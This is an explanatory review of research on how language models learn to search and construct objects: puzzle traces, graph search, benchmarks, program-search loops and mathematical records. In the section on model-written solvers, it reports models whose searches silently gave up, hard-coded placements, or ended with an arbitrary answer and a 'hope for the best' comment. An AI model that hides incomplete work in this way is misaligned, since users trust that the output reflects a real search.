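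Two features of the training made learning easier. Several placements are often equally valid as the next move, so the researchers rewarded the network for predicting any of them, which sped up learning considerably. They also generated new puzzles throughout, 32 at a time for three million steps, so the network trained on about 96 million puzzles without repeats.

#### Choosing a good guess

In this first version, the network learned to guess by copying a search program. For a second version, the researchers wanted it to find guesses that finish the puzzle quickly. They allowed only one guess at a time. If the rules could not then complete the grid, the network started again from the point before the guess, with no memory of what it had tried.

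They call a guess that lets the rules finish the puzzle a backdoor. Even a correct digit may not be one, because it may not unlock enough other cells. If the network gives the available backdoors probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average number of attempts is

1 / (p₁ + p₂ + …)

Training directly minimised the average number of attempts needed to find a backdoor. The usual method would instead raise the probability of each backdoor separately, which can make the search slower. With two backdoors, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 lead to 1.1 attempts on average, while probabilities of 0.3 each lead to 1.7. The usual method scores the second option higher because it heavily penalises the 0.0001.

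The network needed a median of 1.5 guesses with the new method and 2.2 with the usual one. Someone who knew the whole solution, but not which cells were backdoors, would need 2.3 if they picked cells at random. Before each guess, the network also received 81 temporary positions, one per cell, in which to predict the entire grid at once. These positions don't appear in the trace, so part of the search took place inside the network.

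This version solved 99.8% of the random puzzles, so almost every random Sudoku needs at most one well-chosen guess. The result is little evidence about searches that need many guesses in a row.

Giannoulis and colleagues also tested the first method on a version of 3-SAT in which exactly one of the three literals in each clause must be true. With 25 variables and 15 clauses, the network solved 99.1% of instances. These instances may not have needed much backtracking either, because in the paper's example trace the network makes six guesses without reaching a dead end.

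The researchers also gave Sudokus to general models of the time, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and R1, and none solved any. But the prompts told the models to use human solving techniques and not to backtrack, so these scores do not measure how well the models could search.

### What separates the two results

The Sudoku network is a counterexample to the general claim in Patel's title, because it learned to write out a search that a program can check. It also learned to correctly use a "dead end" token, a verdict that rejects a branch much like "none matches -> drop". Something more specific than search must therefore explain Patel's result, and the two studies differ in several ways at once.

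| | Cryptarithms (Patel) | Sudoku (Giannoulis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Existing language model with an adapter | Small network trained from scratch |
| Traces used in training | 719 to 3,695 per run | About 96 million |
| What simple rules can solve | 1 of 659 puzzles without guessing | 99.8% of puzzles with at most one guess |
| Puzzles solved | 1% to 7% | 98.9% |

One likely cause is the amount of guessing required. In Sudoku, the solver can fill in most cells by applying the rules, and a good guess lets it fill in many more. In the cryptarithms, it can deduce almost nothing from the rules until it has guessed several digits.

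Another of Patel's nine problems supports this explanation. The model had to find the rule that turned one string of eight bits into another, where the rule combined up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input. There are 22 ways to choose one copy, 462 ways to choose two and 9,240 ways to choose three. The trained model's accuracy fell as the search grew, from 88% on problems with one copy to 76% with two and 50% with three.

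For this problem, training on traces that Patel designed by hand left the model at about 5% accuracy, because the traces stated the rule without showing how to find it. Patel had more success training the model on its own correct traces, which contained searches it had completed within the token limit. Over two rounds of this training, accuracy rose from 53% to 68%.

The amount of training data could matter just as much. The Sudoku network was trained on at least 26,000 times as many traces as any of the cryptarithm models. In every cryptarithm run, the model's error on the training traces fell almost to zero while its accuracy on new puzzles did not change. Patel takes this as a sign that the search can't be learned from traces, but a model that had memorised a few thousand traces would show the same pattern. Patel varied the model and the design of the traces, but did not vary the amount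 of data by anything close to a factor of 26,000.

Earlier training may also interfere. In some runs on the bit problem, the model could predict the new style of trace with 92% to 95% accuracy when given the beginning of one, but it never started one itself. It began with its usual first word and continued in its old style. A network trained only on Sudoku has not learned an earlier style that could interfere.

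#### Writing down the current state

The Sudoku network may have needed its large training set partly because of how its traces recorded the state of the search. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some training traces listed only the operations, such as subtracting 10 from both sides. Others also included the new equation after each operation, so that the next step depended only on the last few tokens.

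Models trained on the second kind of trace reached higher accuracy with fewer examples. Models whose traces never restated the equation did no better than a model that answered without reasoning. The researchers also prove, for a simplified setting, that when each token depends only on a short stretch of recent text, a model needs only a tiny fraction of all possible traces to see every step they contain. It can then combine those steps in new ways.

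Restating the equation also made the models more sensitive to errors. When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the operations with random ones, the model that restated the equation after every step gave 333 correct answers, compared with 473 for the model that never restated it. A model that relies on its latest written equation carries forward any mistake in it.

By this account, the Sudoku traces should be hard to learn from because they never restate the grid. The network may have succeeded only because it had so many of them. Some of Patel's cryptarithm designs did repeat the evidence for each verdict on the same line, but the models trained on them still failed.

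Neither study settles which difference matters most. Training a small network on millions of cryptarithm traces would show whether data was the obstacle. Testing the Sudoku network on puzzles that need several guesses in a row would show whether it can search deeply.

### Learning to search a graph

The puzzle results do not show whether transformers, the networks behind language models, are poorly suited to learning search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search (2024)* tested this with very small transformers and an unlimited supply of graphs with one-way edges. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next vertex on a path between them without writing any intermediate steps.

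The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Ordinary random graphs seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then built graphs that required each lookahead distance equally often and offered no useful shortcuts. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 vertices. When the training examples required at most 12 steps of lookahead, the network could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

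The researchers worked out the network's method by changing parts of its internal computation and observing the effect. For each vertex, the network stores a set of vertices reachable from it. If A's set contains B and B's set contains C, the next layer can add C to A's set. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers are enough for fairly long paths.

As graphs got larger, the networks had more trouble learning the task, and adding parameters did not help. Training them to write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, even if they are much bigger. This extrapolates a long way from small networks, but the finding shows that a network can be large enough to perform a search and still fail to learn it.

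#### Conditions under which a transformer does learn

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer can learn depth-first search under certain conditions. In their setting, the network writes down one vertex at a time, and this trace records where it has been. The network moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise goes back to the previous vertex.

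Two layers are enough to search a graph. The prompt gives each edge as a start vertex followed by an end vertex. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the position that holds an edge's end vertex also holds its start vertex. The second layer can then find the edges that start at the current vertex and choose an end vertex that the trace has not yet visited. For a graph with N vertices, each of the two layers needs to carry only about N log N information, while a single layer would have to carry an amount that grows as N².

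Extra layers let the network look ahead before it chooses. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can take into account whether the goal lies within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten.

These results show what a transformer can represent. The result about learning applies to the two-layer network. It assumes carefully chosen training data in which no vertex label has a special role, and an idealised form of training that changes the weights continuously instead of in steps. Under these conditions, the network learns a search that works on graphs outside its training data.

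The proof doesn't contradict the 2024 experiments, which used different networks, data and training. The network in the proof must also get wider as the number of vertices grows, so a network of fixed width can handle graphs only up to a certain size.

Both studies also cover only path-finding, so they don't show whether a transformer can learn the much larger searches that colouring and 3-SAT can require.

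### What reinforcement learning teaches

A model trained on a solver's traces learns to imitate the solver's search. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own traces, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the successful traces more likely. The model can then find a method that suits it, but that method may not work on harder problems.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied this with short programs that turn one string of digits into another. Given a program and an output, the model had to find two different inputs that produce that output. One program replaces each digit with the average of that digit and the next, rounded down. If the output begins with 4 and the model tries 3 as the first input digit, the second must be 5 or 6, and the model can continue from there.

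Pang and Wang call this approach *derivation*, and it prunes the search. The alternative, *enumeration*, is to guess a whole string, run the program on it and guess again if the output is wrong.

After training on 18 programs, Qwen2.5-7B was tested on six others. On outputs of the same length as in training, it scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its traces. Of four harder tests, one asked for more solutions, one used longer outputs, one did both, and one used programs whose output differed in length from the input. The model used derivation less than half the time on three of them. Its accuracy on the length-changing programs was 6%, and most of its failures were long runs of guesses that reached the token limit.

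A second model was trained on an equal mix of these problems and problems with only one solution. One of the added programs reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. Given the output 572, the model can subtract 1 from each digit to get 461, then reverse the result to get 164. Only one of the 1,000 possible strings works, so deriving the answer has a much clearer advantage over guessing here.

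The second model did about as well as the first on the familiar test, but much better on the harder ones. On the length-changing programs, it used derivation in 91% of its traces, compared with 48% for the first model. The improvement is surprising because the added problems asked for only one solution, making them less like the harder tests, which all asked for several. But a model trained with more of these problems, three for every original one, was less accurate, partly because of arithmetic slips, even though it used derivation more often.

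Pang and Wang attribute the effect to how much each step narrows the search. They prove that rewarding only the final answer still gives each token credit, on average, for how much it raises the chance of success. A step that eliminates many candidates therefore receives more credit than one that eliminates a single guess. Consistent with this explanation, the model used derivation more often when they gave it fewer tokens or restricted which digits could appear.

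#### Did the model really change its strategy?

The labels may exaggerate the change. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sorted the traces and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100. But the researchers counted any trace that spent most of its length in a repetitive loop as enumeration, even if it had begun with derivation. Some of the apparent switches may be derivations that got stuck in loops.

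The models' internal activity suggests that this explanation is incomplete. A simple classifier could use the first model's activity at the very start of its reasoning to predict its strategy better than chance, before the model had written anything about the program. The second model's strategy could be predicted reliably only after the model had gone through the program's code. The first model seems to have been inclined towards one strategy before analysing the problem.

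The finding also rests mainly on one model. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on the familiar test after the same training, and Qwen3-4B reached 98% after just 20 training steps, so the main comparison excludes both. A model that can easily solve the original problems might not resort to guessing at all.

#### When the checker is simpler than the constructor

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) offers a hypothesis about why reinforcement learning helps. Developers often train a checker on examples of better and worse answers, then use reinforcement learning to train a model to satisfy the checker. In principle, training the model directly on the examples should work just as well, because the checker contains no information that was not already in them.

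The hypothesis is that training a checker first helps when a checker is simpler to learn than a constructor. In graph colouring, for example, the checker's only rule is that neighbouring vertices must differ in colour, which might take few examples to learn. Learning to produce colourings directly from the same examples would be much harder, because many different methods could fit them and most would fail on new graphs. With a checker, reinforcement learning only has to search the much smaller set of methods that satisfy it. If a checker is as complicated as a constructor, training it first should bring little benefit.

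This argument is about how much data a model needs, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will find a good method. Razin and colleagues' small model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles but never generated a correct one. Patel's cryptarithms had a perfect checker from the start, a program that compared each answer with the correct one. Yet the model earned an average reward of at most 0.4% on real puzzles that required arithmetic, which left almost no successes to learn from. On an easier version, where the hidden operation only joined two numbers together, the average reward reached 74%, but the improvement did not carry over to the real puzzles.

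## How do models succeed in constructing large or new objects?

Models that lose track of a long search when they write it out can still produce graphs with hundreds of vertices and codes with more than a trillion codewords. They keep the search out of their reasoning trace by writing a program to do it or by using a mathematical rule that makes most of it unnecessary.

### Scoring an object when nobody knows the best one

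*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on 69 construction problems in 14 families, including graphs, codes, colourings and arrangements of points. As far as Zhang knows, the best possible answer to each is unknown. One problem asks for a graph with as many vertices as possible, in which each vertex has at most four neighbours and a path of at most five edges joins any two vertices. From any vertex, the first step reaches at most 4 others, and each later step reaches at most three times as many new vertices as the step before, so the graph has at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 485 vertices. The largest known graph has 364.

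A program checks whether the submitted object satisfies the conditions, and an invalid object scores zero. A valid object's quality is its size divided by the size of a reference object. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, submitted a valid graph with 203 vertices, for a quality of 203/364, or about 0.56. When the goal is to make something small, such as the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices, Zhang inverts the fraction. Matching the reference scores 1, and the score has no upper limit. A second, separately written program also accepted every object that the first accepted.

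For 30 of the problems, the reference is the best published object. For the other 39, Zhang generated a reference with known constructions and short computer searches, and it may be weaker than the best published object. A score above 1 would therefore be a candidate for a new record only on the first 30.

A valid graph is fairly easy to construct. Five vertices, all joined to one another, satisfy the conditions of the problem but score only 5/364, or 0.01. The difficulty is in making the graph large, just as the difficulty of constructing a Golomb ruler comes from the limit on its length.

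### Results with and without tools

Without tools, each model gave one answer per problem and could use up to 128,000 tokens, including reasoning. With tools, a model could run code and search the web for up to two hours, with no limit on total tokens. The overall score is 100 times the average quality across all 69 problems. The table shows seven of the fourteen runs without tools and all three with tools.

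| Model and reasoning effort | Valid answers | Quality, 30 problems with a published record | Quality, other 39 problems | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, high | 38% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 68% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 75% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 44.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, medium | 86% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 71.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 52% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 43.7 |
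| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 83% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 69.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 100% | 0.76 | 1.04 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high, with tools | 96% | 0.961 | 1.37 | 119.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high, with tools | 100% | 0.985 | 2.43 | 180.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high, with tools | 100% | 0.998 | 1.76 | 143.2 |

GPT-6 Astra returned a valid object every time without tools, and on the 30 problems with a published record it averaged 0.76 of the record. No model beat any of those records, with or without tools.

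Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did worse when it reasoned for longer, because at high effort 32 of its 69 responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Its valid answers averaged about 0.84 in quality at both effort levels, so there is no sign that the extra reasoning improved them, although the two averages cover different sets of problems.

With tools, Astra matched 29 of the 30 records, while Opus 5.5 and Luna matched 23 each. These results are little evidence of discovery, because the models could look up published objects on the web and adapt them. The other 39 problems are slightly better evidence. Astra and Opus each beat the reference on 33 of them and Luna on 25, but objects better than the reference had already been published for some of these problems.

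The overall score also depends heavily on a few problems. In one, Opus constructed a code 27 times as large as the reference, the largest the answer format allowed, and this earned 39 of Opus's 180 points. Without this problem and the ten that involve placing points to avoid small triangles, Astra is slightly ahead.

### What happens as the graphs get larger

In a separate experiment without tools, Zhang gave four models the same kinds of problem at increasing sizes. The table shows the results for graphs in which each vertex has at most three neighbours. The diameter is the largest number of steps allowed between any two vertices. Each quality score averages two answers, and the last column gives the score of Zhang's baseline program.

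| Diameter | Vertices in the largest known graph | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | Baseline program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 132 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 360 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Astra's graphs stayed valid but fell far behind the record. The decline was uneven, especially for graphs with four neighbours per vertex, where Astra scored 0.84, 0.53, 0.98 and 0.15 at diameters 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each score comes from a single answer.

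The high scores at diameter 6 probably come from known algebraic graphs. The Tutte 12-cage has diameter 6, three neighbours per vertex and 126 vertices, which is 0.95 of the record of 132. A related graph with four neighbours per vertex has 728 vertices, 0.98 of the record of 745. Graphs of this type exist for only a few diameters, which do not include 7, 8 or 10. If so, Astra does well when it can recall a suitable graph and much worse when it has to construct one some other way.

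Astra's answer at diameter 7 supports this. Its graph had 195 vertices, while its graph for diameter 6 had about 730. Any graph that meets a limit of six steps also meets a limit of seven, so the diameter 6 graph would have been a valid answer at diameter 7, with a score of 0.55. Astra answered the two problems separately and could not copy its earlier answer, but it could have used the same known graph for both.

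### Writing a program that searches

Unlike a reasoning trace, a program can keep an exact record of its position through billions of steps. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, uses a language model to write part of such a program and improve it over many rounds. One of its test problems was the cap set problem.

A cap set is a collection of vectors, which here are strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. No three different vectors in the set may add up to zero in every position, where the addition is modulo 3 (so 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 both count as zero). The goal is to make the set as large as possible. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, describe how FunSearch sets up the problem:

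1. A person supplies a checker, which confirms that a set is valid and counts its vectors. The person also supplies a simple search, which goes through the vectors in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a forbidden triple.
2. The language model writes the priority function, a short program that gives every vector a number.
3. The system runs the search with that function and records the size of the resulting set as the function's score.
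4. It stores the function, shows the model some of the high-scoring functions found so far, and asks for a better one.

The order in which the search considers the vectors greatly affects how many it keeps. In dictionary order, a search in two dimensions keeps 00 and 01, then rejects 02 because the three add up to zero. In any number of dimensions, it keeps exactly the vectors that contain no 2. Any vector with a 2 completes a triple with two earlier vectors, formed by replacing every 2 with 0 in one copy and with 1 in the other. In eight dimensions this leaves 2⁸, or 256, vectors. FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512, while the largest cap set previously known had 496.

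This division of labour avoids most of the problems that models have when they search in text. The model does not have to keep track of what it has tried, and a bad function wastes only one run because the checker measures the actual set. The checker also returns the set's size instead of just marking it wrong, so the system can compare two imperfect functions and build on the better one. The search never backtracks, relying instead on pruning within each run and on the model for better orderings.

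AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same loop to longer programs. According to Zhang, its mathematical study covered 67 problems.

In X-evolve, by Zhai and colleagues, the model marks parts of its program as adjustable and lists several options for each. Three parts with three options each give 27 programs, and one program in the study represented about 10¹⁵. An ordinary search then uses the programs' scores to pick the options, so the system needs up to a hundred times fewer calls to the language model than earlier methods. X-evolve found a set of 19,946 elements that improved the known lower bound for an independent set problem from information theory. It also improved the bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions.

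These results came mainly from Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 4 Maverick, two models far weaker than those in the Endless Exam. Zhai and colleagues report that the choice of model mattered little as long as it followed instructions. Human guidance mattered more, and for both problems the search improved greatly when they told the model which symmetries and neighbouring positions to base its scores on. So the weaker models set new records inside a long loop with exact scoring, while the much stronger models, which had two hours and were not given such a loop, set none. However, the two studies used different problems, and the models in the Endless Exam could have written their own loop.

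### When a model's shortcuts make a search worse

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied the usual case, in which a model writes a solver and gets up to four chances to fix it, rather than thousands of scored attempts. The study covered 100 combinatorial problems, including Golomb rulers, with 4,577 instances in total.

Each model wrote solvers in three ways. In the first, it wrote the whole search in Python. In the second, it described the variables and conditions in Python and left the search to OR-Tools, a conventional solver. In the third, it wrote this description in MiniZinc, a language designed for such descriptions, and OR-Tools again did the search. The table shows the share of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds.

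| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 29% | 63% | 61% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 44% | 70% | 72% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30% | 52% | 54% |

All three models did best when they described the problem in Python and left the search to the solver. MiniZinc produced fewer answers, probably because the models know it less well, but its answers were the most often correct, at 89% to 93%, compared with 61% to 86% for the models' own searches.

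Wang and colleagues then asked the models to make their solvers efficient as well as correct, and suggested standard techniques such as tighter bounds and better orderings. For the two stronger models, this changed the results by at most 3.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, the share of correct solutions fell from 44% to 37%. The programs were not reliably faster either. With the two Python methods, 40% to 63% of the instances that both versions solved took longer with the new techniques.

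The ruler problem shows how a shortcut can make a solver miss the right answer. If a model limits the solver to lengths up to 10 when searching for the shortest five-mark ruler, the solver will correctly report that none exists within that limit, but miss the shortest ruler, which has length 11. A limit of 12 would have saved time without excluding the answer. A limit is known to be safe only if someone has proved it. On problems where the models added limits they had not verified, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose limits were usually correct, and fell by 6.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose limits were often wrong.

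Other shortcuts replaced a complete search with a partial one or added so many redundant conditions that the solver slowed down. Some of the models' own Python searches gave up without reporting it, even when nobody had asked for speed. For the problem of fitting squares into a larger square, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that put every square in the same corner if there were more than 34. DeepSeek-V3.2 ended another search with an arbitrary path and a code comment to "hope for the best".

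A model that leaves the search to a solver can still describe the problem incorrectly. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer may skip cities, but two of the models required a visit to every one, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the runs with OR-Tools and traced them all to mistakes in translating the problem for the solver. The most common causes were omitted conditions (38%) and misunderstandings of the answer format (36%).

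The four rounds of fixes could not catch these mistakes because they tested only whether the program ran, finished in time and used the right format. FunSearch also lets a model invent shortcuts, many of them surely bad, but it measures the result of each one with an exact checker and builds on those that score well. Wang and colleagues say that their findings do not extend to loops of that kind. Their study therefore gives more reason to distrust untested search shortcuts than to distrust shortcuts in general.

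### Using structure in place of search

The largest possible cap set in six dimensions contains 112 of the 729 vectors. Nobody knows the largest cap set in twelve dimensions, where there are 531,441 vectors. Zhang asked GPT-6 Astra for a twelve-dimensional cap set without giving it tools. Both of its answers took a 112-vector set C in six dimensions and joined each vector in C to every vector in C, including itself, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 vectors of twelve digits each.

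The result is always a cap set. Suppose three of the long vectors add up to zero. Their first halves, a, b and c, all belong to C and also add up to zero. They cannot all be different, because C is a cap set. If two are equal, say a = b, then c = −2a, which equals a modulo 3, so all three are equal. The same reasoning applies to the second halves. The three long vectors are therefore identical, so no three different vectors in the set add up to zero.

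The rule also makes checking easier. A direct check of the large set would go through about 79 million pairs of vectors and look for the third member of each triple. Given the proof above, checking the 6,216 pairs in the small set is enough.

Astra's 12,544 vectors are 97% of the record of 12,928, but the true maximum may be much larger, since the proven upper limit is 50,571. Mathematicians have used Astra's method, taking products of cap sets, for decades, and Zhang's baseline set also has 12,544 vectors. The model still had to produce a 112-vector set to start from, which the other three models in the experiment could not do. The best of them averaged 0.65 of the maximum in six dimensions.

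The choice of ingredients can matter more than the model's general strength. In another family, the task was to construct a code with words of 24 symbols, in which any two words must be easy to tell apart. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, combined four copies of a 343-word code with two copies of a ten-word code to get 343⁴ × 10² words, or about 1.38 trillion. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort used weaker ingredients and got one trillion.

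#### Why more search time barely helped

Zhang also ran conventional search programs for 10 seconds and for 600 seconds. The baseline in this comparison is the better of the search result and a known construction. In eight of the families, including cap sets, codes and colourings, the longer run improved the baseline by less than 10% on every problem measured. In ten dimensions, the cap set search improved from 1,140 vectors to 1,202, but the baseline did not change because a product construction already gave 2,240.

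Searching for sixty times as long helps little when the number of candidates grows exponentially. If every choice doubles the number of candidates, sixty times as many attempts cover only about six more choices, since 2⁶ is 64. A cap set in ten dimensions involves a choice about each of 59,049 vectors. The search programs improve a set by small changes rather than guessing blindly, but a highly structured set may differ from an ordinary one in almost every element, and there may be no sequence of small improvements that leads from one to the other.

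In the colouring problems, a simple rule can produce large colourings, though not record ones. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to N so that x + y = z never holds among numbers of one colour, with N as large as possible. From a colouring that reaches N, we can make one that reaches 3N + 1 with one extra colour. We keep the old colouring for the first N numbers, give the next N + 1 numbers the new colour, and repeat the old colouring on the last N. Two numbers from the middle block always add up to something beyond it, so x + y = z never holds in the new colour. With six, seven and eight colours, the searches reached 364, 1,093 and 3,280 after 10 seconds and were no further after 600. Each of these is three times the previous one plus one, as the rule would give. The records are 536, 1,696 and 5,362, about half as large again. The eight-colour record comes from a better rule of the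 same type, which turns the six-colour record into 10 × 536 + 2.

More search time did help with placing points. When the goal was to make the smallest triangle formed by any three points as large as possible, the longer run roughly doubled that triangle's area. A program can move one point slightly and immediately check whether the smallest triangle has grown, so small improvements add up.

These results apply to the search programs that Zhang used, each running as a single process. A better search algorithm might gain more from the extra time.

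#### Finding structure that nobody has written down

A model can recall a product of cap sets because it is in the literature. Seka and Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Discovery of Algebraic Graph Constructions*, tested whether a model can find structure in graphs that do not appear in the standard catalogues. They gave GPT-5.5 the raw list of connections in a graph and a few basic facts, such as its number of symmetries, and asked for a short rule that produces the same graph. For example, a rule might replace each vertex in a ring of five with a triangle, and join every vertex in a triangle to every vertex in the neighbouring triangles. The model could run computer algebra software to analyse the graph and test its ideas. A single exact test then checked whether the rule produced the same graph.

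The main test used 100 graphs with up to 25 vertices, chosen for their high symmetry, and the model found a rule for every one. A program that tried every combination from a fixed list of templates found rules for 21 of them, and a search of graph databases identified none. On a separate set of 50 random graphs with 16 vertices, another language model scored the quality of the rules on a five-point scale, and the scores fell steadily from 5.0 to 2.3 as symmetry decreased. For some of the least symmetric graphs, the model being tested could only list the connections one by one.

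The model started with a finished graph in every case, so it did not have to construct an object from its required properties alone. The study shows that a model can discover a rule without just looking it up, and that this approach works only if there is a rule to find.

### Elliptic curve records

Recent records for elliptic curves came from combining a structure found by a mathematician with a very large search. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate many others. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate them all. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

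A list of n independent points on an elliptic curve proves that the curve's rank is at least n. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* page lists 31 points for a curve of rank at least 31. Anyone can check that the points satisfy the curve's equation, and a standard calculation confirms that they are independent. Such a list cannot show that the rank is no higher. For the later record of 32, theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the rank is exactly 32 only if two standard conjectures hold.

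Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell presented curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days of each other. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they used an unreleased version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, and that both know the field well. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, found a curve of rank at least 32. By 19 November, three such curves were known.

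Humans devised the method behind all these curves. In 2006, Elkies discovered that slicing a particular surface in the right way gives curves that are unusually likely to have high rank, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column. This was the only surface known to be useful for finding such curves until Li began to find others in August 2026. AI helped people search the curves that such surfaces produce, and people have since found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a human constructed the geometric object that makes the records possible.

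Li estimates that the searchers have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves, so even with Elkies's method, a curve of rank 32 is extremely rare. The records stopped at 32, which suggests that the AI systems made the existing method faster to apply rather than finding a better one. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. He now sees no sign of one.

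### Constructions reached by argument

Some objects are counterexamples to a general claim, and how hard they are to check depends on the claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture states that if a certain determinant computed from a polynomial map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the original. A counterexample is easy to confirm with ordinary algebra, by computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means no map can reverse it.

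The invariant subspace problem concerns infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. These lists form a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. An operator is a linear rule that turns each list into another without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. One example moves every entry one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. Any list that starts with 0 still does, so the lists that start with 0 form an invariant subspace, a flat part of the space that the operator never moves a list out of. The question was whether every operator has a closed invariant subspace (one that contains the limits of its own sequences) that is neither the single point zero nor the whole space.

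Every linear operator on a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, because every complex matrix has an eigenvector and the line through it is invariant. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators with no such subspace on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles need not make sense. The question for Hilbert spaces stayed open until 2 December 2026, when Anthropic released a paper by an internal Claude model that answers it with a counterexample. The paper is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

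The model constructed an operator from linked blocks that shift entries along. Trial and error or a loop like FunSearch's would not have helped much, because no program can run through the infinitely many subspaces and confirm that the operator preserves none of them. There is also no obvious score for how close a failed operator is to success. The construction therefore had to come with a proof, which others can check.

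Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt this version from the source files, and three separate proof-checking programs accepted it. These programs confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so the auditors also checked that the statement was the right one. They traced each definition and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, the proof no longer passed, as it should, because the claim is false without that condition. If we start with any nonzero list and apply the operator repeatedly, the finite combinations of the results always form an invariant subspace, and they never fill the whole space.

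## What do checking and construction scores show about reasoning ability?

A program can show that a model's answer is wrong, but not why the model got it wrong. The cause of such errors was publicly disputed in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy on four puzzles fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that even reasoning models cannot reliably reason beyond their training data. Others replied that the test was at fault.

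### Four puzzles and a collapse

In each puzzle, the model had to construct a list of legal moves that led from a starting position to a goal. A program replayed the list, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The puzzles were:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which n discs take at least 2^n − 1 moves
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forward into one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves
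- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time

The main comparison was between models with and without long reasoning: two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the others. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and every model failed on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached that size, these models also wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

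Solution length alone did not predict failure. Claude solved nearly every five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. It could go wrong as early as the fourth crossing.

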